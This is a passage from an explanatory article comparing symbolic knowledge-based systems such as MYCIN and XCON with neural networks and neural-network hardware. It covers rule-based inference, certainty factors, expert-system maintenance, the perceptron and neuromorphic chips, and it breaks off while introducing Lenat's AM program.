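# Neural-network hardware and knowledge-based systems as routes to artificial intelligence

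## What the two approaches are, and what counts as neural-network hardware

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks that take intelligence when people do them, such as diagnosis, translation or planning. Researchers have taken two main approaches since the 1950s. One is symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and manipulates them by stated rules. Its best-known products are knowledge-based systems, programs that draw conclusions from a store of written facts and rules. The other approach uses neural networks, which are programs made of layers of numerical units. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that training adjusts.

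The two routes differ in cost, in how their abilities grow, and in how far people can inspect and correct the result. Comparisons between them often go wrong at the start because a neural network is a kind of program, while neural-network hardware is a kind of machine, and only some of those machines resemble a brain.

### One task, two programs

When bacteria grow in a blood sample from a patient with a fever, either the patient has a bloodstream infection or bacteria from the skin got into the bottle. The doctor often cannot wait to be certain. *Production Rules for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* explains that growth may appear within 12 hours, but identifying the organism takes 24 to 48 hours or more.

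Hospitals have rules of thumb for judging whether a positive blood culture indicates infection or contamination. Hamilton Health Sciences' *Interpretation of Blood Culture* (2020) lists the chance that a single positive culture is contamination as under 1 percent for *Staphylococcus aureus* and *E. coli*, but 78 percent for coagulase-negative staphylococci, which commonly live on skin. It also lists signs of true infection, including the same organism in more than one culture, the same organism at another site such as the lungs, and growth in under three days.

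A programmer could turn that guide into a symbolic program almost line by line. One rule might read: IF the organism is a coagulase-negative staphylococcus AND only one culture is positive, THEN the culture is probably contaminated (0.78). The term for the organism is a symbol, a pattern in the machine's memory that stands for something. The facts and rules form the knowledge base, which a person can read and edit one entry at a time. A separate, general program called the inference engine finds the rules whose conditions hold for the patient and draws their conclusions, which can in turn satisfy the conditions of other rules.

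MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on infectious disease, had this structure. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* classes it as an expert system, a knowledge-based system for one specialist task, and says such a program should provide expert-level solutions, be understandable to people, and accommodate new knowledge. The University of Hong Kong's *MYCIN* reproduces one of the program's rules: if the infection is a primary bacteremia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence (.7)" that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

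An artificial neuron handles the blood culture by arithmetic. Write each clue as an input that is 1 if present and 0 if absent: x₁ for more than one positive culture, x₂ for the same organism elsewhere in the body, x₃ for growth within three days, x₄ for a common skin organism. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, an adjustable number that sets the strength of that connection, and adds up the products and a constant b:

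s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b

Another formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, which the programmer can treat as the probability of a true infection. If, for illustration, the weights are 2.5, 2, 1 and −3, and b is 0.5, a skin organism that grew within three days in a single culture gives s = −1.5 and p ≈ 0.18. A second positive culture adds 2.5 to the sum and raises p to about 0.73.

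Training sets the weights in a real network. The programmer starts with arbitrary values and feeds in past patients whose diagnosis is known. After each patient, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a common version, each weight changes by a small step size times the error times the input. If the first patient above did have an infection, the error is 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. With a step size of 0.1, w₃ rises from 1 to 1.08, w₄ from −3 to −2.92 and b from 0.5 to 0.58, while w₁ and w₂ don't change because their inputs were 0. The same patient would now score 0.22. Useful networks repeat this over enormous numbers of examples and arrange neurons in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. When Kurshan (2023) surveyed the field in *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, the largest models were already nearing or passing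 a trillion adjustable numbers.

If a hospital finds that its contamination rate is 60 percent, not 78, someone edits one number in the knowledge base and leaves the other rules alone. To make the same correction in the network, its owners would retrain it on local records, which would change many weights at once. But the network can be built from recorded cases alone, without a doctor who can put the knowledge into words.

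### Where the ideas came from

The earliest artificial neurons held something very like written rules. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a nerve cell as a switch that fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active and no inhibitory one is. They equated each firing with a statement that is true or false. Give such a cell two inputs and a threshold of two, and it computes AND; lower the threshold to one, and it computes OR. They proved that any network without loops is equivalent to a logical formula with time delays, and that every formula of that class has a network. Their worked example was an illusion in which a cold object, touched to the skin for a moment, feels warm. With N₁ for the heat receptor, N₂ for the cold receptor and N₃ for the cell behind the sensation of heat, the condition is

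N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) OR [N₂(t−3) AND NOT N₂(t−2)]

so the person feels heat if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then fell silent. The wiring was fixed by assumption, and a designer therefore had to know the answer before building the network. That result also removes a tempting but mistaken way of drawing the contrast: networks of neurons can express logic perfectly well. What separates the two routes is how the content gets in.

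Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, made the connections trainable. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he argued that the nervous system may not store images to look up, and that an organism instead retains a preference for one response over another, held in its connections. Because the brain's detailed wiring is largely random and differs between individuals, Rosenblatt described it with probability theory rather than symbolic logic.

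Newell and Simon (1975) stated the symbolic approach most explicitly, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns; expressions, which are structures of symbols; and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they meant intelligence of human scope. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that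 any such system, if large enough, can be organised further to achieve general intelligence. They offered the hypothesis as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

The success of large neural networks doesn't weaken the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, because another method might work too. It does more to challenge the claim that they are necessary, because engineers build these networks without writing expressions about the world into them. It is a weak defense of necessity to point out that the networks run on digital computers, which are themselves symbol systems. Newell and Simon explicitly meant more than that a universal machine can carry out any computation; they were making a claim about the architecture of intelligence. Running on a digital computer doesn't settle what architecture a system has, since a simulated thunderstorm runs on one too.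 The more serious defense is that analysis may yet find structures inside trained networks that work as symbols, which experiments will have to test.

Edward Feigenbaum, who led expert-system work at Stanford, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that an agent's problem-solving power comes primarily from its specialist knowledge and "only very secondarily" from the generality and power of its inference method. His evidence included PUFF, a program that interprets lung-function tests. Its builders removed the rules about infections from MYCIN and used the rest as PUFF's inference engine. They then worked through 100 cases with a lung physiologist to extract 55 new rules, in under 50 hours of contact with the expert. On 150 further cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with expert interpretations about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match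 was required. These figures measure agreement with expert opinion rather than with the patients' actual conditions, but PUFF does show that one engine could serve two specialties once the knowledge was changed.

Feigenbaum also saw that the labour of *knowledge-based* programming would lie in drawing knowledge out of people. Much expertise is private because experts cannot state it; the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". *Knowledge-Based Systems* (1985), a set of slides from the height of the expert-system period, summarised the method as "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know."

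### The program and the machine

A general-purpose computer can run a knowledge-based system or a neural network. The perceptron, for example, existed in two forms, one of which was a software simulation. According to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*, Rosenblatt's team ran the simulation on an IBM 704 mainframe and trained it to tell which side of a card a black dot was on. The weights were numbers in the computer's memory.

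The other form was a purpose-built machine, the Mark I Perceptron. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes it part by part. A camera focused a picture on a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Effectively random wiring connected the sensors to 512 "association units", each of which switched on when its summed input passed a threshold. The association units fed eight response units, whose on-or-off states classified the picture. The machine's entire memory was the positions of 512 potentiometers, variable resistors that small electric motors could turn. Each position was the weight of one association unit and set a voltage anywhere between −11 and +11 volts.

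To train the Mark I, the operator showed it a picture, noted which response units gave the wrong value, and flipped a switch for each. Feedback then drove the motors of the active association units until the response was correct, while the operator checked progress every few seconds. Even at full voltage, the shafts turned only about a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. Wiping the memory for a new experiment took about twenty minutes, and the operator knew a stage had finished when the motors went quiet. Lehigh University's *Principles of Neurodynamics* records that the Mark I, in the Smithsonian since 1967, ranks as the first dedicated AI computer.

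If any computer can run a neural network, special hardware matters only because it does the work more efficiently, but that efficiency is important because networks need so much arithmetic. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each has a million weights, and one pass through it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions. Training repeats such passes over a vast number of examples. A rule-based program spends most of its time comparing symbols and branching, so a chip full of multipliers would do little to speed it up. The choice of chip can favour one approach, but it doesn't determine which could, in principle, produce intelligence.

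### Three senses of "neural-network hardware"

"Neural-network hardware" usually means digital accelerators, which are chips built to do matrix arithmetic fast, such as the graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Jung, Kalcher and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Computing*, took the Nvidia A100 as the standard of its day. It performed roughly 19.5 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second, each a single addition or multiplication, and drew up to 400 watts. Such a chip contains no neurons. The network is data and instructions, so the same chip can also run a physics simulation.

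Spiking neuromorphic chips build artificial neurons into their circuitry. Each neuron stays idle until it receives or emits a brief pulse, called a spike, and the timing of the spikes carries information. The main attraction is that idle neurons use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons. It usually runs spiking neural networks, which differ in design from the networks behind today's chatbots, so engineers cannot simply move a trained chatbot model onto the chip.

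Analog in-memory devices, by contrast, keep the ordinary network and change how the arithmetic happens. The device stores each weight as a physical property, for instance the conductance G of a memory cell. A voltage V across the cell produces a current G × V, and currents that meet on a shared wire add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

This produces the neuron's weighted sum without fetching any weights from a separate memory. The result is less precise, because physical quantities drift and pick up noise. The Mark I was a forerunner of this design, since its potentiometers both stored the weights and set the voltages that the response units summed.

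Writers often group spiking and analog devices together as "neuromorphic", a term for any chip whose circuits imitate features of the brain. Jung and colleagues, for example, list analog computation and event-driven operation together as traits of neuromorphic chips. But a spiking chip can be digital, as Loihi is, and an analog array need not spike. An energy or accuracy figure for one kind of device is therefore weak evidence about the other.

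Neuromorphic hardware is also distinct from brain-like AI, meaning AI whose design copies how the brain computes, whatever chip it runs on. Spiking networks have run mainly on GPUs, as Jung and colleagues report, because GPUs are available and adaptable. Conversely, an analog array can run an image classifier that owes the brain no more than any other neural network does. Rosenblatt's own interest lay in the design. A perceptron, Rosenblatt (1962) insisted, is "first and foremost a brain model", and only then a source of ideas for inventors of pattern-recognition machines. The combinations look like this:

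| Program | On a general-purpose computer or digital accelerator | On neuromorphic or analog hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based system | MYCIN, PUFF | Possible in principle, since threshold neurons can compute logic |
| Ordinary neural network | Perceptron simulation on the IBM 704; current chatbots on GPUs and TPUs | Mark I Perceptron; analog in-memory arrays |
| Spiking neural network | Simulations on GPUs | Loihi 2 |

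The most capable AI systems in December 2026, including chatbots, are neural networks that companies train and run on digital accelerators in large data centres. Neuromorphic chips serve mainly low-power uses, such as processing sensor signals in battery-powered devices. Jung and colleagues, writing in 2023, expected conventional chips to run into physical limits and thought that neuromorphic or light-based hardware could become the basis of a new era of computing, but frontier AI has so far kept growing without either. Symbolic programs are still used as components. A language model can pass an equation to an algebra program, a question to a database or a proof to a checker, and use the result. Kurshan cites an early example, GPT-4's connection to the symbolic mathematics tool Wolfram Alpha.

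## How a knowledge-based system stores knowledge and reasons

A knowledge-based system keeps the facts of the current case in working memory, separate from its knowledge base. Working memory starts almost empty for each case and fills up as the inference engine draws conclusions. The engine can use forward chaining, which starts from the facts and derives whatever follows, or backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for facts that would settle it.

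### Four rules, run both ways

Here is a small rule base for the blood-culture problem, simplified and without certainty numbers:

- R1: IF the same organism grew in two cultures, THEN the infection is real.
- R2: IF the infection is real AND it has no other known source, THEN it is a primary bacteremia.
- R3: IF it is a primary bacteremia AND the organism entered through the gut, THEN suspect *Bacteroides*.
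- R4: IF the infection is real AND the patient has an artificial heart valve, THEN order a heart scan.

Suppose a doctor enters four facts: repeated growth, no other source, entry through the gut and an artificial valve. A forward-chaining engine finds every unused rule whose conditions are all in working memory, fires one, adds its conclusion to working memory and starts again. When several rules are ready, this engine fires the one with the lowest number.

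| Cycle | Rules ready | Fires | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | repeat growth, no other source, gut entry, artificial valve |
| 1 | R1 | R1 | the four facts + real infection |
| 2 | R2, R4 | R2 | the four facts + real infection, primary bacteremia |
| 3 | R3, R4 | R3 | the four facts + real infection, primary bacteremia, suspect *Bacteroides* |
| 4 | R4 | R4 | the four facts + real infection, primary bacteremia, suspect *Bacteroides*, order heart scan |

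A backward-chaining engine begins with a goal, here "suspect *Bacteroides*", and an empty working memory.

| Step | Current goal | What the engine does | Working memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suspect *Bacteroides* | finds R3 and takes its first condition as the next goal | empty |
| 2 | primary bacteremia | finds R2 and takes its first condition | empty |
| 3 | real infection | finds R1 and takes its condition | empty |
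| 4 | repeat growth | finds no rule, so asks the doctor, who answers yes; R1 fires | repeat growth, real infection |
| 5 | no other source | asks; yes; R2 fires | the above + no other source, primary bacteremia |
| 6 | gut entry | asks; yes; R3 fires | the above + gut entry, suspect *Bacteroides* |

Both runs identify *Bacteroides*. The backward run needs three answers and never uses R4, and a "no" at step 4 would have ended it after one question. But it never suggests the heart scan, because nobody set that as a goal. Backward chaining therefore suits a consultation, in which each fact requires a question or a test, while forward chaining suits incoming data whose importance nobody knows in advance.

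### Matching rules to facts

Real rules contain variables. R1 in full would read: IF organism x grew in culture c AND organism x grew in culture d AND c is not d. The engine has to find values of x, c and d that fit, which programmers call pattern matching. With 100 growth results in working memory, a naive engine checks 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs for this one rule. It then repeats the work on the next cycle, even if only one fact has changed.

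Charles Forgy, at Carnegie Mellon University, removed most of this repetition in the late 1970s with the Rete algorithm (*rete* is Latin for "net"). Rete compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network. One layer keeps a list of the facts that satisfy each condition, and later layers keep the combinations that satisfy a rule's first two conditions, its first three, and so on. A new fact passes through the network once and updates only the lists it affects. When the 101st growth result arrives, the naive engine checks 10,201 pairs, while Rete compares the new result with the stored ones in each of the two roles, which takes about 200 checks. If several rules share a condition, Rete tests it once for all of them. Rete uses extra memory to store the partial matches, and it saves less work if most facts change on every cycle. For ordinary rule bases, it made hundreds or thousands of rules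 practical.

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN project's history, describes an index of the rules that could establish each property. MYCIN's inference engine tried only the rules listed for its current goal.

### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

MYCIN stored each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, such as "organism 1, stain, gram-negative", with a certainty factor between −1 (disproved) and +1 (certain). Each rule had a premise, made up of conditions, and a conclusion with its own certainty factor. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* reports 200 rules in the original program, and an editor's note says there were almost 500 by 1978.

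One of Shortliffe's example rules assigns an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, with certainty 0.8 if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. If those three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, MYCIN takes the lowest, 0.6, as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48 for the conclusion. If any condition scores 0.2 or less, MYCIN drops the rule without checking the remaining conditions, which spares the doctor some unnecessary questions.

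When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

a + b(1 − a)

so 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule removes half of the doubt that the first left. The order makes no difference, since the formula equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. MYCIN at first combined the support and the opposition separately, then subtracted the opposition from the support. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* works through a case in which eight or nine rules bring the support to 0.999 and a single opposing rule has strength 0.8. The difference, 0.199, falls below the 0.2 threshold, so one opposing rule cancelled the effect of all the supporting rules. From about 1977, MYCIN treated the opposition as a negative factor, added it to the support, and divided the sum by 1 minus the smaller of the two absolute values.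 The same evidence then gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

The formula's result also approaches certainty as weak clues accumulate. Ten rules of strength 0.2 give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. That is reasonable if the clues are independent, but fever and a high white-cell count are partly the same evidence. Nothing in the engine prevented double counting, so rule writers had to group related clues into one rule or lower their factors by hand. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas for combining them. It repairs the definition by tying the factors to a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false.

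Yet the recommended treatment depended little on the exact numbers. In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's factor to a coarser scale. With only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended treatment in none. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this partly to medicine, where one drug often covers many organisms, and partly to the rule base, where chains of rules were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion. Rounding would have mattered more in a field that required one exact diagnosis.

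The factors also combined probability with the harm a mistake could do. The experts gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burn patients because it is likely, often fatal and resistant to common antibiotics. A reader could see the number and change it, but couldn't tell how much each judgement had contributed.

### "Why" and "how"

While MYCIN worked, it built a tree of its goals, recording the rules it had tried for each and whether they succeeded. A doctor could query this record by typing WHY or HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the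 rule that needs the missing fact. A second WHY moves one level up the tree, to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree to show where a fact came from. MYCIN cites Rule 027 for the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen, and prints "You said so" for the stain because the doctor had entered that result.

These answers are faithful because the program reads them off the same goals and rules that produced its behaviour, which matters for safety. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN answered WHY by searching for the rule in which the current goal appeared and the goal that this rule served. The answers were shallow, because MYCIN could not explain why a rule was medically sound. Its developers had left out most of the underlying causes, and they discovered how much was missing when they tried to teach students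 from the rule base. Rules good enough for diagnosis made little sense to learners.

### The blinded evaluation

In an earlier test of MYCIN, the judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed about the best treatment, which made the results hard to interpret. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which the MYCIN team later reprinted as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, removed the first problem. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford then prescribed from the same written summaries, before anyone had identified the organism. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions in random order, without knowing that a computer had written some.

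| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | mean 55.5%, range 42.5–62.5% | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The result supports the claim that MYCIN performed at specialist level on this task, but does not establish that it was better than the specialists. The best specialist received 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than MYCIN, and Yu and colleagues' significance test shows only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good. They also acknowledge that ten cases are few. The test left out part of the work, since a person had already examined each patient and decided what to include in the written summary.

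Even so, MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* says its builders expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. A session asked 50 or 60 questions and could last 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The project's medical experts were also leaving, and the researchers wanted to work on the program's scientific shortcomings in a new setting. The researchers stopped developing the knowledge base in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made it badly out of date. Their next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy. A session took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced a form that doctors already filled in by hand. Stanford's cancer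 clinic began using ONCOCIN in 1981.

### What reasoning costs

MYCIN's delays came mainly from a crowded computer. The reasoning itself was cheap, partly because its rules could say so little. For rules like R1 to R4, which have no variables, only AND in their conditions and one definite conclusion each, an engine can find everything that follows in time proportional to the size of the rule base. It must remember what it has already worked out, however. Suppose every rule has two conditions and the engine works backward without remembering earlier answers. The number of goals at the bottom of the search is then (2 × rules per goal) raised to the power of the depth:

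| Rules per goal | Depth 2 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | 36 | 7,776 | 60,466,176 |

Memory removes repeated goals, but it can't help with goals that are different, and a richer language creates more of those. If the knowledge base includes statements such as "either the sample was contaminated or the patient is infected", the engine has to consider both possibilities. With n true-or-false statements there are 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, which is about a billion for n = 30 and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for n = 300. Deciding whether any combination makes every formula in a set true is the propositional satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows of a method that finds solutions quickly in every case. Such a method would also give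 quick solutions to a huge family of other hard problems. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and modern solvers routinely handle industrial problems with very many variables because those problems have structure to exploit.

First-order logic adds variables, relations and the words "every" and "some", which a knowledge base needs to state general laws. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always decide whether a first-order conclusion follows. The problem is semi-decidable, which means that a systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but may run forever if it doesn't. While the search is still running, a user can't generally tell whether it will find a proof.

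Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman showed in the 1980s that a small addition to a language can make reasoning in it much harder. They studied a small language for describing classes, such as "a person all of whose children are doctors", and asked how hard it is to decide whether one description always covers another. In the basic language, the time needed grows at most with the square of the descriptions' length. Adding a single operator that narrows a relation, as in "all of whose *male* children are doctors", makes the problem as hard as proving that a propositional formula has no solution. Designers therefore have to give up some expressiveness, some speed or the guarantee of a complete answer. Cyc, a vast common-sense knowledge base, keeps an expressive language and relies on specialised reasoners to make it usable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed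 Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,100 of them.

### Where rules break

Running a knowledge-based system faster does not help when its rules do not cover a case. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered into MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and the program accepted it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, which reports the episode, also cites a MYCIN rule that male patients are not pregnant. Evidently no rule connected amniotic fluid with pregnancy. A person makes that connection without preparation, but a rule base contains it only if someone wrote it down or wrote rules that imply it.

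Exceptions cause a different failure. "All birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" imply that Tweety flies. If Tweety turns out to be a penguin, that conclusion still follows, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. Adding "penguins don't fly" produces a contradiction, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The rule's author could change it to "all birds fly except penguins", but it would also need exceptions for ostriches, chicks and birds with broken wings. MYCIN avoided much of the difficulty by collecting evidence for and against each organism and deciding only at the end.

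McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the frame problem in 1969, while trying to describe actions in logic. Suppose a rule says that moving a patient to ward B makes the patient's location ward B. The rule does not imply that the patient's blood type stays the same, so the programmer must add a statement that it does, called a frame axiom. Age, allergies and every other property that moving doesn't change require frame axioms too. A system with 100 kinds of action and 500 properties could require nearly 50,000 of them. Philosophers have since used the name for the broader puzzle of how a mind decides which of its beliefs an event affects without checking them all.

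### Reasoning with exceptions

Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) allows rules of the form "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, conclude that x flies". The consistency check fails for a penguin, so the rule does not apply. Defaults can conflict. If Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are not, the defaults support two equally legitimate sets of conclusions about a Quaker Republican, and the logic provides no way to choose between them. The consistency check also takes a lot of computation because it is a satisfiability problem, and in first-order logic no procedure can always complete it.

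Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, store the reasons for each conclusion the engine has drawn. If the laboratory in the forward-chaining example reports that it mislabelled the second culture, the system removes "repeat growth" and then "real infection", which had no other support. It then withdraws the primary bacteremia, the suspicion of *Bacteroides* and the heart scan in turn. An engine without such records would leave all of these in working memory.

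Defaults also offer an answer to the frame problem, which is to assume that a property persists unless something changes it. The obvious version, a logic that merely keeps the number of changes small, failed on an example from Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott in which someone loads a gun, waits and fires at a victim. The logic allows the expected story, but also one in which the gun unloads for no reason during the wait and the victim survives. Reiter later replaced the thousands of frame axioms with one statement per property: it holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. This solves the problem of writing the axioms down, provided the author has listed every action that can affect the property, but it doesn't solve the philosophers' version of the frame problem.

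Answer set programming is a practical programming language for default reasoning. The rule that birds fly becomes "x flies if x is a bird and there is no proof that x is abnormal", with a separate rule that penguins are abnormal. A new exception can be added with one more rule, without changing the original. The language has two kinds of negation, one for "there is no proof of p" and one for "p is false". A hospital needs both to distinguish a patient with no recorded penicillin allergy from one who has tested negative for it.

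Most answer set solvers first replace every variable with every possible individual, a step called grounding. With 1,000 individuals, a rule with three variables can produce a billion copies. The system that Tudor and colleagues advocate, s(CASP), skips grounding and keeps the variables. It works backward from a query, much as MYCIN did, and returns only the part of the solution needed to answer it. The proof also serves as an explanation. When a query fails, the program can prove its negation and show why. Other researchers have used s(CASP) with the event calculus, a logic of actions in which properties persist by default, to check a model of a patient-controlled pain relief pump.

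Tudor and colleagues score s(CASP) as fully meeting 17 of 18 requirements for trustworthy AI, all except analogy. This scoring is more an argument for the system than a test of it, because one of the system's developers is a co-author, two of the requirements are the paper's own additions, and the comparison with Cyc and deep learning isn't based on a common set of tasks. For natural conversation, s(CASP) also depends on a language model to translate between sentences and logic. Tudor and colleagues acknowledge that queries about settings with many objects can run for a long time, and that developers often keep logic programs small for that reason. They report that analysing the program in advance often brings even large queries in a simulated household below one second.

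## How knowledge is put into a rule base: EURISKO, XCON and Cyc

Engineers can reuse an inference engine for a new subject, as PUFF showed, but the rules have to come from people who know that subject. During the expert-system boom, knowledge engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), lists five steps: recognise a problem, define the task, choose a design, acquire the knowledge and maintain the system. The middle three overlap in practice, because engineers often understand the task properly only once they start acquiring the knowledge.

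### Interview, encode, test, repair

DEC let customers choose their own components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 parts that had to fit together, and about a fifth of orders lacked something essential. DEC had tried and failed several times to check orders with ordinary programs. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose expert system R1 later became known as XCON. McDermott describes in *The Formative Years* how the rules got into the system.

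To build XCON, McDermott first spent several days at DEC interviewing an engineer who had already divided the job into subtasks, and he left with two configuration manuals. This knowledge was then encoded as rules, one of which is roughly: IF the current job is to place circuit boards, AND the chosen board connects terminals and has no panel space yet, AND a suitable frame has enough free slots, THEN check for panel space. About 250 such rules, which took three person-months to produce, could configure simple orders.

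McDermott then tested the program on harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. When an expert found a mistake, he and the expert worked out when the program's action was wrong and what it should have done instead. The repair usually took several rules, because the conversation also reminded the expert of related cases. After five months the program had 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task. At the start of that period, McDermott had guessed that the program already held about half the knowledge it needed, but it held only a third.

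In late 1979 six experts checked the program's output for 50 recent orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten involved finer details than human configurers normally worked out. DEC put the program into use and expected that it would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right.

### Why knowledge became the bottleneck

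From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors, and confusion by the person reporting. The first three were faults in the program's knowledge, so the program was failing on about 24 percent of orders. McDermott concluded that it had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that customers could place.

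DEC's experts had the difficulty that Feigenbaum had described. They remembered much of what they knew only when a mistake reminded them, so each new piece of knowledge required a test case and some of an expert's time. For two subtasks, they swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant, and he wrote those parts as fixed procedures. But they had left things out, and his team later replaced the procedures with rules. Researchers call this dependence on slow, piecemeal extraction the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

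Rules added one mistake at a time also make a rule base hard to read. In 1980 McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting the program in a newer rule language. They removed 100 rules that only tested whether a subtask was finished, 50 that looked up component data, and 150 that were redundant or too narrow. They added 50 for new abilities and for the old procedures, which left about 500. The program then began to grow again:

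| Date | Rules | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Five months of testing and repair |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | 250 rules for new functions, 100 for missing knowledge |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Extended to all VAX-11 computers built in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

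The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987), which reports that XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. Changing half of its 6,200 rules each year meant changing 3,100, or about 12 every working day. By then DEC was rewriting XCON in another new language, designed to make maintenance easier.

DEC's first maintenance group for XCON had 12 people: a manager, three who collected component data, five who maintained and extended the program, and three who organised its use across the company. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. DEC later set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, and Polit judged maintenance to be probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC kept paying for it because XCON did a job that had delayed its factories.

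Some of this cost came from the way XCON stored its knowledge. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a system at AT&T that configured telephone equipment from a knowledge base of product descriptions. Its language had no general "or" and no "not", a restriction that is consistent with Levesque and Brachman's results. These limits let the program check each new entry for contradictions, and product experts could read the entries with a little help. Changes became quicker and safer to make, but no less frequent. Some AT&T products changed nearly as fast as DEC's, and the engineers could not control when.

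### Programs that wrote their own rules

If people are the bottleneck, a program might discover knowledge for itself. Douglas Lenat tried this in his 1976 doctoral project, AM (the Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. It kept a list of possible tasks, each with a numerical score for its worth, and always chose the one with the highest score. It then applied the heuristics relevant to that task, which could fill in examples of a concept, propose new tasks or create new concepts.

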